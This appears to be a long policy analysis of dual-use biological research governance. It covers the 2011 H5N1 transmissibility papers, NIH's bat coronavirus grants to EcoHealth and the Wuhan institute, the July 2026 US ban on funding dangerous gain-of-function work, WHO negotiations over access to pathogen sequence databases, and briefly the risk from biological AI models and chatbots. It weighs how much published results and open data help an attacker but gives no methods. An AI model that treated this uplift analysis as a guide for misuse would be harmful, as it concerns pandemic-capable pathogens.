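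Publication, however, is permanent, so a mistaken publication is much harder to correct than a mistaken delay. Publication also helps more laboratories repeat the work, including some less careful than those in Rotterdam and Wisconsin. Enemark cites an estimate by Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani that the chance of someone accidentally catching such a virus in a laboratory approaches 20% over ten years. Fouchier answered that scientific research had never set off a pandemic. Laboratory infections with other viruses have gone unnoticed, though.

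People also disagreed about deliberate misuse. Fouchier and two colleagues argued that anyone with bad intentions could already find the methods in print. Enemark replies that a paper gathers scattered knowledge into one clear account, which can considerably reduce the time and skill a reader needs. This seems right, though a paper passes on little hands-on skill.

It was uncertain how dangerous the viruses were. None of Fouchier's ferrets died after catching the altered virus through the air, and virologists disagreed about how it would behave in people. Enemark notes that this uncertainty weakens both sides' arguments, because a milder virus would do less damage as a weapon but a warning about it would also be less useful. He concludes that the Dutch government could not really have calculated whether the benefits outweighed the risks, because it had no reliable probabilities and no common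 measure for health and security.

### Moving the decision to the funding stage

By the time the board saw the two papers, it could no longer influence the experiments. American policy therefore moved towards earlier checks. In March 2012 the White House told agencies to review the research they were already funding, and NIH looked at 785 projects that used the listed germs and toxins. It classed ten of the projects as research of concern, and seven of those involved flu.

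In October 2014 the White House suspended new grants for gain-of-function research on flu and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The timing was due to safety lapses at federal laboratories that summer, not to misuse of a published paper. The laboratories had accidentally shipped live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox and sent out a dangerous flu strain. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a framework under which a panel reviews proposals likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous before NIH can fund them. A July 2026 policy went further.

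American funding conditions also affected the Netherlands, where some flu research depended on American money. The Dutch government told parliament in 2015 that the US government now considered much the same things before awarding a grant as the Dutch did before granting an export licence. Checking at the grant stage has the advantage of coming before anyone has made the virus, but reviewers have to guess what an experiment will find. It also misses research that the government does not fund.

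### What the papers gave to an attacker

Both papers have been open to everyone since 2012, so the information is certainly available. Its offensive value is much less clear. The board had access to classified information and still split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's paper, though both sides agreed that the results raised dual-use concerns.

Two groups reached the results independently, by different methods, at about the same time, which is the strongest evidence that a capable state could have obtained them without the papers. Publication would therefore have saved a well-equipped weapons programme months, or perhaps a few years. A less skilled group would have been further from finding the results alone, but also less able to use them. Publication probably gave the most help to people in between, with good laboratory training but no experience of this problem, though nobody has measured how much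 it helped.

No one is publicly known to have used either paper for an attack or a weapons programme. The Dutch government told parliament in 2015 that a biological attack was not very likely, partly because an effective weapon is hard to make. But the absence of known cases is better evidence that no one has used the papers in an attack than that no one has used them to prepare for one in secret.

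The benefits are nearly as hard to document. H5N1 has been spreading among American dairy cattle since 2024, the sort of event the research was meant to help with. Laboratories compare virus sequences from outbreaks with lists of changes linked to adaptation to mammals, and the 2012 papers are among the studies behind those lists. It is much harder to find a decision about cattle, vaccines or public warnings that would have been different without them. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak*, a 2025 review, argues that limits on studying altered viruses now make pandemic risk harder to assess. That is a reason to think such research could be useful, but it doesn't show what these two papers achieved.

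## US funding of coronavirus research in Wuhan, and the 2026 funding ban

In June 2014, a few months before the White House paused new gain-of-function grants, NIH began funding a study of bat coronaviruses in southern China. The grants went to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied diseases passing from animals to people, and EcoHealth gave part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Covid-19 broke out in Wuhan in late 2019. The grants have been a political issue in the United States ever since, and they helped bring about a July 2026 policy that bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function work anywhere and for all life sciences research in countries of concern.

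### The grants and the audits

The SARS coronavirus, which killed almost 800 people in 2002 and 2003, descends from bat viruses. EcoHealth's project aimed to find related viruses that could infect people, before one caused another outbreak. The researchers sampled bats, tested the blood of villagers living nearby, and studied in the laboratory which viruses could enter human cells. By 2020 NIH had awarded the project about $3.7 million, of which about $600,000 went to the Wuhan institute over five years. The institute's high-containment laboratory, which China built with French help, cost about $44 million. The US Agency for International Development also supported work at the institute through PREDICT, a virus-hunting programme.

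EcoHealth had to send NIH yearly progress reports and supervise its Chinese partner, the Wuhan institute, because NIH had no direct agreement with the institute. In 2016 NIH officials asked whether part of the project fell under the pause. They let it continue on condition that EcoHealth stop and tell them at once if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Later, mice infected with one altered bat virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH said in October 2021 that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately. EcoHealth answered that it had described the result in its 2018 progress report and that nobody at NIH had objected. NIH also said that the viruses in the experiment were too distantly related to the Covid-19 virus to have become it.

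The health department's inspector general examined about $8 million of NIH awards to EcoHealth and criticised both organisations in January 2023. EcoHealth was almost two years late in filing a report due in September 2019, and NIH was slow to ask for it. EcoHealth also could not get the experiment records that NIH wanted from the Wuhan institute. The auditors found about $89,000 in costs that the grants should not have covered, roughly 1% of the total. They also concluded that NIH had not followed its own procedures when it abruptly ended the bat coronavirus grant in April 2020.

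In September 2023 the health department barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years. In January 2025 it barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five. The department cited missing records, poor supervision and probable breaches of the grant's terms, and in neither case accused anyone of helping to build a weapon.

### Where the pandemic came from

American intelligence agencies agree that the virus that causes Covid-19 was not developed as a weapon, but they disagree about its origin. In 2021 four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards natural infection from an animal, with low confidence, while the FBI leaned towards a laboratory accident, with moderate confidence. The Department of Energy moved to the laboratory explanation in 2023 and the CIA in January 2025, both with low confidence. The White House has endorsed that explanation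 since April 2025. In June 2025 a WHO expert group concluded that the weight of the available evidence pointed to animals, but the group could not rule out a laboratory accident without data that China had not supplied.

None of this settles whether the grants spread capability. The scientists in Wuhan could have learned something new from the American-funded work, or nothing, whether the pandemic started with an accident there or at a market.

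### Whether the grants passed on capability

The Wuhan scientists were among the world's leading experts on bat coronaviruses when the 2014 grant began. Shi Zhengli's group at the institute had helped to trace SARS to bats in 2005, and in 2013 it reported growing a live bat relative of the SARS virus. Daszak co-wrote both papers, and American money had supported some of the earlier work, so the group had gained its knowledge partly with American help. But EcoHealth mostly organised fieldwork and analysed data. It had no virology laboratory of its own, so it could not have taught the Wuhan group much about laboratory work.

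Some of the knowledge also went from China to the United States. For a 2015 paper on the risk from bat coronaviruses, the Wuhan group supplied a genetic sequence and scientists at the University of North Carolina did the main experiments. The most disputed laboratory work under the EcoHealth grant appeared in 2017 in an open-access journal, where any government could read it. Publication may have helped others, but it gave the Wuhan institute no advantage over them.

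The most likely gain was practice, since scientists who spend five years on a set of experiments get better at them. But the American share of the cost was only about $120,000 a year, which Chinese agencies could easily have paid. In 2018 EcoHealth, the Wuhan institute and the North Carolina group proposed more ambitious coronavirus work, asking the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, for about $14 million. DARPA rejected the proposal, but the partners kept any ideas they had exchanged while writing it.

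The offensive value of this research is doubtful. A virus that spreads freely is a poor weapon for most states, because the attacker cannot keep it away from its own population. Knowledge of how coronaviruses infect people could still be useful to a weapons programme. According to a declassified US intelligence report of June 2023, some Wuhan staff had worked with scientists linked to the Chinese military, on subjects that included vaccines and laboratory safety. Such knowledge could have reached a weapons programme through this work, but no public evidence shows that it did.

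The grants therefore probably added little to China's offensive capability. This judgement rests mainly on published work, because the institute never handed over its laboratory notebooks.

Much of the American argument was about whether NIH had paid for "gain-of-function research" at all. Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's second-ranking official, told a House subcommittee in May 2024 that it had, in the generic sense of the term, but not in the narrower sense that required a special review. The government has since changed its definition of the term.

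### What the 2026 policy bans

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025. According to Reason (2025), it ordered an end to funding for dangerous gain-of-function experiments in countries of concern such as China, and required the health department to suspend such experiments elsewhere until a permanent policy was ready. The White House science office had 120 days to revise or replace a 2024 policy on risky research, but took more than fourteen months. In the meantime, it was unclear whether the older rules that the 2024 policy was meant to replace still applied (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

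The new policy, dated 20 July 2026 and released eight days later, forbids federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of any of these outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
2. weakening people's immunity to the agent, or a vaccine's protection against it;
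3. making it resistant to useful treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Earlier rules applied to a limited list of germs. The new rules depend on the possible consequences of the work, as Cobb (2026) explained to members of a federation of scientific societies in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. The possible harms include the release of hazardous information, so the rules could cover a project because of what it would teach others, even if no germ escaped the lab. The H5N1 experiments of 2011 would have had great difficulty getting funding under the fourth and fifth outcomes.

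A second category, "potential" dangerous research, covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes but should not if the scientists take precautions. It can get federal money after several checks. The lead scientist must state in writing whether the proposal falls into either category. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution weighs the risks and benefits and helps write a plan for avoiding the forbidden outcomes. An official at the institution certifies the application, and the funding agency checks it independently. A single national review body, independent of the applicants, then has about 90 days to recommend for or against funding. Its members must include specialists in medicine, laboratory safety, law enforcement and national security. In a declared health emergency, or for work critical to national security, the government can ask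 for a decision within 30 days.

The review body may also audit up to 25% of the statements in which scientists say that their work is *not* dangerous. A scientist who made one false statement a year for three years would have at most a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) of having any of them audited, and the auditors would still have to spot the problem. But the penalties are severe enough to deter some people. The government can withdraw current grants and bar a scientist or a whole institution from life sciences funding for up to five years. Anyone whose project unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of dangerous research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. This fixed deadline should help avoid disputes like the one over when EcoHealth had reported its mouse result.

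The rules for foreign research are simpler and broader. The policy forbids funding for life sciences research in any country of concern, and it defines life sciences so broadly that the ban would cover a study of diabetes in China as well as one of bat viruses. It also forbids funding for such research by listed institutions or people elsewhere outside the United States, but not inside it. In countries not on the list that have weak laboratory oversight, an agency may fund risky work after assessing the threat and the institution.

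Purely computational work is also exempt, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country or entity of concern. The full rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make what the software has designed. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House will instead convene a group of agencies to follow developments where AI and biology overlap. The exemption makes some sense if laboratory work is still the main obstacle to building a weapon, but less for a design that would save a skilled team a lot of time, because sending the file to another laboratory requires no grant.

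### The missing list and guidance

The ban on entities of concern depends on a list that the Director of National Intelligence and three cabinet departments must draw up. The policy gives two deadlines for the agencies' guidance, one near the beginning of the text and another near the end.

| Task | Days allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the national review body | 90 | 18 October 2026 |
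| Draw up the list of entities of concern | 120 | 17 November 2026 |
| Funding agencies issue guidance to institutions | 120 | 17 November 2026 |
| Heads of departments and agencies issue implementation guidance | 180 | 16 January 2027 |
| Institutions set up their own review committees | 180 | 16 January 2027 |

Neither the list nor the guidance appears to have been public in early December 2026. The list is not necessarily late, since the officials need to publish it only "as appropriate" and could keep some or all of it confidential. The guidance looks late by the 120-day deadline given in NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), but not by the 180-day deadline.

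Scientists whose work NIH has suspended have the most reason to care which deadline the government meant, because the suspensions last until both the guidance and the review body are in place. In 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects as potentially dangerous, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site.

### The dispute over the policy

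The U.S. government says the policy replaces several complex and subjective rules with one clear standard, and will prevent laboratory accidents, protect knowledge of high-risk experiments and restore public trust. It argues that some experiments have risks that no likely benefit could justify. It also says the policy does not prohibit essential medical products or hinder ordinary research.

Critics mainly doubt that the standard is clear. Marc Lipsitch, the Stanford epidemiologist whose estimate of laboratory infections figured in the bird flu debate, has long wanted stricter oversight, but he told the reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy's purpose was to chill all research on infectious disease.

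The wording gives Lipsitch good grounds for concern. A project is forbidden if it poses a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, but it can still get funding if it only "could potentially" lead to one. The policy defines "potential" as a likelihood that relevant experts consider non-trivial, but it never defines "substantial". Two honest committees could therefore classify the same experiment differently. A footnote also says that reviewers should weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical products, though the main text bans dangerous research outright.

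The suspended tuberculosis projects show how much research a broad definition can cover. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. But scientists who develop antibiotics need to know how bacteria become resistant to them, and resistance is on the list. Huxiu reported that some of the suspended projects studied antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen.

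The American Society for Microbiology fears that the policy will weaken the response to future outbreaks, but its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that it was a step towards holding the rest of the world to American standards. Within the US, he said, the government should spend money on safer facilities and better training rather than risk banning useful work. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported similar fears among infectious disease and biosafety experts. Safer facilities would reduce accidents but would not stop an attacker from using published results, so Segal's proposal addresses only part of the government's case.

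Some biosafety advocates want public oversight to be entirely separate from the department that pays for the research, which according to Reason would require an act of Congress. The funding agencies will set up the new review body and will not have to follow its recommendations. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists three bills that would require independent federal review or ban federal funding. Congress would also have to act to stop privately funded work. For now, institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report their dangerous or potentially dangerous privately funded projects once a year, while others are only encouraged to follow the rules.

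### How NIH checks its foreign partners

A ban on listed partners works only if the agency knows who the partners are. In October 2026, GAO's *Research Security* reported that NIH had met 14 of the 15 federal requirements it examined, including those on training and foreign recruitment schemes. NIH was still working on the fifteenth, which concerns institutions certifying that they run research security programmes.

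NIH mostly relies on what scientists and universities disclose. Beyond the checks it must make before an award, it generally compares those disclosures with other sources only if someone makes an allegation. GAO pointed out that this is a weakness because foreign interference often involves undisclosed ties. NIH also does not ask for every past affiliation. The form would probably reveal a listed partner if the scientist answered honestly, but might not otherwise.

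From 2017 to 2025 NIH received 697 allegations of foreign interference. It found disclosure violations in 264 cases, or 38%, and NIH or the institution took action in 223 of those. These figures are very weak evidence of how much offensive capability leaked. A violation may be an unreported salary from a foreign university, the research may have concerned any disease, and the 697 cases are not a random sample. The number of violations that involved dangerous pathogens would be more informative, but the published totals do not list those violations separately.

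According to GAO, 570 of the 657 allegations that NIH had received by November 2024, or 87%, involved China. GAO also noted that some Chinese programmes may target ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States, which may expose those researchers to more allegations. NIH (2026) says it judges cases on objective behaviour, and in 2024 it published the chart it uses to decide when to ask questions. But if people report Chinese colleagues more readily than others, the allegations are already biased when NIH receives them.

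The duty to report foreign work also has limits. NIH's *Reminder* (2026) defines a "foreign component" as a significant part of a project that takes place outside the United States. Most papers with foreign co-authors meet that definition, but NIH says that supplying a single laboratory material might be too minor to count. That is sensible for most of medicine but less so for dangerous pathogens, since one shipment of bacteria was enough to matter in Iraq. Teaching a visitor a difficult technique in an American laboratory would not count as a foreign component either, although long visits are one of the better ways to pass on skill.

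NIH has closed some of the gaps that the Wuhan grants exposed. After a GAO report on foreign partners, it changed its rules in January 2024 so that a foreign laboratory funded through an American grantee must provide its notebooks and data at least once a year. Its computer system withholds the next payment on certain grants if a progress report is missing. According to congressional testimony by Valdez (2025), NIH began giving foreign partners direct grants in 2025, which creates a relationship with them that it lacked in Wuhan.

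People disagree about whether these repairs were enough. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, has cited GAO's concerns to justify further restrictions. *Foreign collaboration* (27 UNIHTED, 2026), a newsletter critical of Bhattacharya, objects that GAO had already marked its recommendation as carried out. GAO's decision confirms that NIH wrote the rule, but it doesn't prove that a foreign laboratory would obey it in a crisis. The payment check also applies only to the American grantee, whose progress report is supposed to cover the foreign partner's work.

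### What ending cooperation costs in visibility

Some scientists and officials defend cooperation with difficult partners by arguing that it lets outsiders see what those partners are doing. The aid to former Soviet laboratories is the best evidence for this view, because it gave Americans access to more than 30 institutes they otherwise had no right to enter.

Contact with the Wuhan institute also produced useful information. American diplomats visited it and warned Washington in January 2018 that its new high-containment laboratory had a serious shortage of trained technicians and investigators. Scientists who worked with the institute knew its staff, its methods and many of its virus sequences. An outsider could have learned some of this from published papers, but probably not the shortage of trained staff.

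The access failed when the United States needed it most. After the pandemic began, neither EcoHealth nor NIH could get the notebooks, and the WHO's experts could not get the data they requested. An American grant gives the funder a contractual right to information, but a foreign government can prevent its laboratories from honouring that right. Withholding $120,000 a year was too small a threat to sway the Chinese government. Contact of this kind reveals only what a partner is willing to show, which helps in judging ordinary safety and competence but is much less useful for detecting a secret programme or investigating an accident.

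The Wuhan institute can continue its research with Chinese funds, so the ban will probably reduce American knowledge of the work more than China's ability to do it. The ban may also reduce contact between scientists that involves no US funding. NIH says that if a grant does not allow foreign components, its publications should generally have no foreign co-authors, so an American scientist may drop a Chinese colleague to be safe. Limits on access to American genetic databases reduce contact further.

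The government can reply that it should not pay for dangerous experiments in laboratories it cannot inspect, whatever it might learn from them. This argument is strong when applied to work on the seven outcomes, because the harm from an accident could far outweigh the value of the information. It is much weaker for routine disease surveillance, which carries less risk and may give the first warning of an outbreak. The policy bans both in countries of concern. Its emergency procedure speeds up reviews of potentially dangerous research but makes no exception for partners in those countries, even during an epidemic there.

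## Pathogen samples and sequence databases: the WHO negotiations

Grants like the ones to Wuhan reach only a few laboratories. Far more pathogen data crosses borders through databases that scientists everywhere use to track outbreaks and design tests and vaccines. Since July 2025 WHO member states have been negotiating rules for this exchange, and they disagree about whether people should have to identify themselves to use the data. Most supporters of registration want it so countries that share data can claim vaccines and medicines in return. Registration might also help keep the data from people who would misuse it.

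### How scientists share sequences now

Scientists share pathogen sequences largely through specialised databases that set their own policies, as Strobeyko explains in *When science meets sovereignty*. GenBank, which NIH runs, lets anyone search and download sequences without registering or giving a name, an employer or a reason, though its servers may log visitors' internet addresses. GenBank also exchanges new entries with partner databases in Europe and Japan, so closing one of the three would do little to restrict access.

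GISAID, which flu researchers launched in 2008, requires more of its users. They must register, identify themselves and accept a data access agreement before they can see any sequences. They promise to credit the laboratories that supplied the data and not to share it with anyone who has not registered. Each user therefore has a named account, but GISAID has little information about what people do with the data afterwards. A newer database, Pathoplexus, lets scientists choose between open release and restrictions that expire, according to Cullinan (2026) in *Pandemic Talks*.

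GISAID's rules grew out of a dispute about fairness. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to WHO laboratories because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Third World Network, a campaign group that supports developing countries in the WHO talks, describes GISAID's registration as protection for the people who submit data.

Fast sharing made a large difference in the COVID-19 pandemic. The genome of the new virus, sequenced by a laboratory in Shanghai, went online on 11 January 2020. Two days later, the US National Institutes of Health and the American company Moderna settled on a vaccine design without waiting for a sample of the virus. A volunteer received the first dose on 16 March.

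The genome could have come out sooner. The Shanghai laboratory had finished it by 5 January, but Chinese authorities had restricted publication. A scientist in Beijing had sent GenBank a nearly identical sequence on 28 December, but the database's staff asked for missing technical details, got no answer and never published it. Neither delay came from checks on who could read the data. Scientists later uploaded millions of coronavirus sequences to GISAID, which requires users to register, so registration is compatible with sharing on a very large scale.

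But it gives power to whoever runs the database. In March 2023, GISAID temporarily locked out several scientists who had found and analysed Chinese data from the Wuhan market linked to many of the first COVID-19 cases.

### What countries would give and get

Member states adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO, but left an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) for later. The Independent Panel points out in *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* that countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they have adopted the annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

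Developing countries have a good reason to insist on this order. During the pandemic, countries shared samples and sequences within days, but many poorer ones waited months or years for vaccines, tests and treatments (Muhoozi 2026, *Legal experts reject WHO-proposed pathogen sharing model*). Developing countries do not want to promise fast sharing again before they know what they will get in return.

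In March 2026, the IGWG Bureau, the officers who run the negotiations, published a full draft, *WHO Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing System* (2026). It would apply to pathogens that can spread steadily among people and cause a pandemic emergency. A country that found one would have to send samples to at least one laboratory in a WHO-coordinated network and upload the sequence to at least one WHO-recognised database, and could choose which laboratory and database to use. Each sample and sequence would carry a permanent identifier showing where it came from.

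In return, manufacturers that had signed a contract with the WHO would owe it a share of their products. In a pandemic, the target is 20% of each company's vaccines, drugs and tests for the disease as they are made, and companies would donate at least half of that share. Manufacturers would also make yearly payments and choose at least two other kinds of help, such as licensing their products to factories in developing countries. University researchers would only have to involve scientists from the laboratory that supplied the material, and tell the WHO if they planned to use it commercially.

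Countries still disagree about when the duty to share begins. At the September 2026 talks, many developed countries wanted a country to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Others replied that they should assess a pathogen first, because a new virus from a remote animal population might pose no immediate risk to people.

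The WHO's members had hoped to adopt the annex in May 2026. They have since extended the deadline to the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without an agreement, and more rounds will follow in January, February and March 2027. Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, who co-chairs the talks, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). An EU negotiator, Americo Zampetti, had warned in September that ideological polarisation over access could derail the whole agreement, according to Cullinan's *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (2026).

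### Security rules in the March draft

The draft sets fairly strict rules for samples. Laboratories in the network would need the staff, equipment and security to handle dangerous pathogens, and would have to tell the WHO each time they passed a sample on, so the WHO would know which institutions had received it.

The rules for sequences are much looser. A recognised database would have to follow "appropriate" information security practices, keep each sequence's identifier and tell users about their obligations. It would not have to register users, check their identity or record what they downloaded. The identifier would therefore help someone trace a sequence to its source, but not find out who had read it.

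Everyone in the system would have to use the material only for pandemic prevention, preparedness and response, and obey existing laws on biosecurity and export control. Database operators who don't know who their users are cannot tell whether they comply. The draft also requires databases to warn users that rule-breakers may lose access "where applicable", but operators could not enforce this if anyone can download the data without an account.

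The WHO's director-general could withdraw recognition from a laboratory or database that broke its terms. But the draft sets no specific cybersecurity standard and creates no duty to report break-ins or laboratory accidents.

Negotiators' positions have shifted somewhat since March. Third World Network reported that by July negotiators increasingly agreed that the system needed a way to identify users, but were still discussing how to do it. In another report, it said that countries had not agreed that identifiers on the data could replace user registration.

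### The African and European models

Two competing proposals reached the July 2026 talks. *The Federated Model* (2026), the Africa Group's proposal, would have each country or region keep its sequences on its own servers or with a recognised host. Users register once and send an analysis to the server that holds the data. The server runs the analysis, the system logs it, and the user receives only the results. Nobody can download a raw sequence, even in an emergency.

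The EU's *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026) would keep today's mix of open and registered databases and place them under common terms. The country supplying a sample or sequence would choose one of three settings. Green attaches no benefit-sharing conditions, orange requires a promise to sign a contract later, and red requires a signed contract first. Countries could also continue sharing outside the system.

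| Who is asking | Federated model (Africa Group) | Hybrid model (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who will not register | Nothing | Sequences that the supplying country put in an open database |
| A registered researcher | Results of analyses, but no raw sequences | Raw sequences, on the terms the supplying country chose |
| A manufacturer with no WHO contract | Nothing | Green material at once; orange material after promising to sign |
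| A manufacturer with a WHO contract | Results of analyses | Raw sequences and samples |
| A laboratory that needs a physical sample | A sample for a defined purpose, under a transfer agreement | A sample under a transfer agreement |

In theory the federated model is much more secure than the other, because it leaves no copies in circulation and records every query. But it would be hard to operate as written. A company making a genetic vaccine needs the sequence of at least one of the virus's genes, because the vaccine contains a version of it. The company could therefore make the vaccine only if its design counted as a "result", and part of the sequence would then leave with the design. Moderna's two-day start in January 2020 depended on having the sequence itself.

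The Africa Group says queries would take about 5 to 30 minutes, and points to a European network that already works this way across 22 countries. That network handles human genomes and is designed to protect patients' privacy. Nobody has tried the method on a fast-moving outbreak. Security would also depend on every national server. Some of the countries that hold the most interesting viruses have little money to protect their servers, though they could use a regional host instead.

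The hybrid model would cause less disruption, but each supplying country would decide how secure its sequences were. A country that valued speed or scientific prestige could put a dangerous sequence in an open database, and stricter countries could do nothing about it.

### The February letters

Critics of the draft sent two open letters in February 2026, before the March version appeared. On 8 February civil society groups wrote to the officers running the talks, complaining in *Concerns Over Bureau's Text on PABS Annex* that the text left out the user registration, data access agreements and enforceable contracts that 80 developing countries had proposed in December. They mainly feared that companies would again take the data and give little back.

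More than two dozen scientific organisations and researchers signed the letter of 10 February, according to Third World Network's *Scientists Warn of Critical Biosecurity Gaps in Pandemic Agreement* (2026). They objected on security grounds to anonymous access and to the lack of any duty to report risky research, laboratory accidents or cyber intrusions. A laboratory can recreate some viruses from a published sequence with made-to-order DNA, and the signatories feared that AI tools would make it easier to design harmful ones. Their demands, listed in Down To Earth's *Civil society, scientists raise alarm over safety gaps in WHO pandemic pact*, included verified identities, monitoring of access and binding agreements for every user, but the March draft met almost none of them.

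The signatories were right about the gaps in the text, but it is much less certain how much danger those gaps add, because using a sequence also requires materials and hands-on skill.

### Objections to putting conditions on access

Developed countries and drug companies worry that conditions would slow research. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that the EU and other industialised countries argued that contracts covering every user from the earliest stages would burden small companies and encourage scientists to avoid the WHO system. The drug industry's federation, IFPMA, similarly complained about overlapping obligations in its *Statement at the fifth meeting of the open-ended Intergovernmental Working Group* (2026).

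These parties have an interest in easy access, but Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit that campaigns for affordable medicines, also opposes the link. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues on its behalf that a company can often get the same virus or sequence elsewhere, so threatening to withhold it gives countries little leverage. It may also be impossible to prove which sequence led to a product. He would rather governments demand a fair share when a manufacturer applies for permission to sell a pandemic product, a step it cannot avoid.

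How much delay registration causes depends largely on its form. An outbreak that doubles every five days grows about sevenfold in two weeks, so a committee that took two weeks to approve each user could do serious harm. An online form that takes ten minutes would cause almost no delay. The EU's health data rules require registration and permits, as Schouten describes in *Registration for Secondary Use Data Access*, which makes it harder to argue that registration is impractical. But those rules cover patients' records, and researchers who use them seldom need an answer the same day.

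### Would registration for fairness also improve security?

Most of the pressure for registration comes from countries and groups that want a share of the benefits. According to Third World Network, the 80 developing countries want databases to identify users so that the WHO can enforce the system's rules. A civil society letter to the WHO's head, *IGWG6 CSO Letter to DG*, calls for identity checks to prevent "digital biopiracy", the use of a country's genetic data without giving anything in return. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), from a think tank of developing countries, objects that without registration nobody can tell who used the data or whether they owe anything. Eleven legal experts who opposed the hybrid model mentioned biosecurity, but only alongside their fourth objection. If governments took Love's advice and claimed their share at the point of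 sale, fairness would no longer require registration, and its supporters would have to defend it mainly on security grounds.

A register of users that is adequate for collecting benefits may be poor at stopping an attacker. A drug company has a legal address and a product to sell, so it gains little by lying about its identity, and the WHO could pursue it years later. Someone planning an attack has a strong reason to lie, and a penalty afterwards would come too late. The database's operators would have to verify identities and detect suspicious behaviour in time to act.

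Verifying identities would not stop a government from gaining access through a respectable institute. The University of Baghdad, for example, could have registered under its own name in 1986. *The Federated Model* also promises every country identical access, which is reasonable if the aim is fairness, but a security system has to be able to refuse access.

Open copies of sequences are a further weakness. At the November talks, Pakistan argued that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having lawful, traceable access to it (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). This is a good answer to Love about companies, which want legal certainty, but an attacker would be willing to use an unlawful copy. The United States, which runs GenBank, the largest open source of sequences, announced in January 2025 that it was leaving the WHO and would stop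 negotiating the agreement, so the annex would not bind GenBank.

Requiring users to register under their real names would still deter some people, and after a suspicious outbreak investigators could see who had downloaded a rare sequence. Database operators could also detect an account copying the entire collection, which matters for proposals to put tiered limits on the data used to train biological AI models. The Brussels Times' *Open access or open extraction* points out that anonymous downloads leave no such trail.

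These benefits are small for a virus that is already spreading, since many laboratories will have samples and can sequence them. They are larger for a virus that few people hold, such as one found only in remote wildlife. Keeping the system secure therefore requires strict checks on a small number of sequences, and making it fair requires light registration of everyone who uses any sequence that could lead to a product. The March draft of the annex includes neither measure, but negotiators could add both.

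Nobody is publicly known to have used a sequence from GenBank or GISAID in an attack. That is weak evidence about who has tried, because GenBank could not identify the people who downloaded a particular file.

### The American limits on health data

The United States has begun to refuse users by country, though for a different kind of data. On 4 April 2025, NIH closed its controlled-access databases to institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. Researchers must apply to use these databases, which mostly hold detailed information about people. They include dbGaP, a large collection linking volunteers' genes to their health. NIH also closed its national cancer registry data to the same countries.

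A Justice Department rule that took effect four days later restricts bulk sales or transfers of Americans' personal data to the same six countries. For human genomes, "bulk" means data on more than 100 people. The rule does not cover pathogen data mixed in with human genetic data. GenBank's pathogen sequences remain open to everyone, including users in the six countries.

The US government was mainly worried that foreign states would use the data to track or blackmail Americans, or to get ahead in AI and biotechnology. Some American politicians have also warned of weapons aimed at people with particular genes, but nobody is known to have built one. So the data that the United States closed off is probably less useful for a biological attack than some of the data it left open.

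NIH could act quickly because it had already approved each user and knew where they worked. It has no comparable list for GenBank. The ban is still a blunt form of screening because it depends on where an institution is. A Chinese scientist at a university in Boston keeps access, while an American at one in Shanghai loses it. Cancer researchers in China, who had used the American registry heavily, lost access even if no one suspected them of anything. Approved users in other countries can still download the data, and NIH relies on them not to pass it on.

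## Biological AI models and chatbots used for health research

AI developers also train models on the sequences that scientists upload to databases such as GenBank. Two kinds of AI now help with health research. A biological AI model learns from data such as DNA or protein sequences and can predict what a mutation will do or propose a new protein. A chatbot learns mainly from text and can explain a paper, plan an experiment or suggest why one failed.

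Biological AI models are hard to use without scientific training, so the main fear is that they will extend what experts can do, perhaps by helping them design a virus that spreads more easily than any in nature. The main fear about chatbots, which answer anyone in plain language, is that they will help novices do work that used to require an expert.

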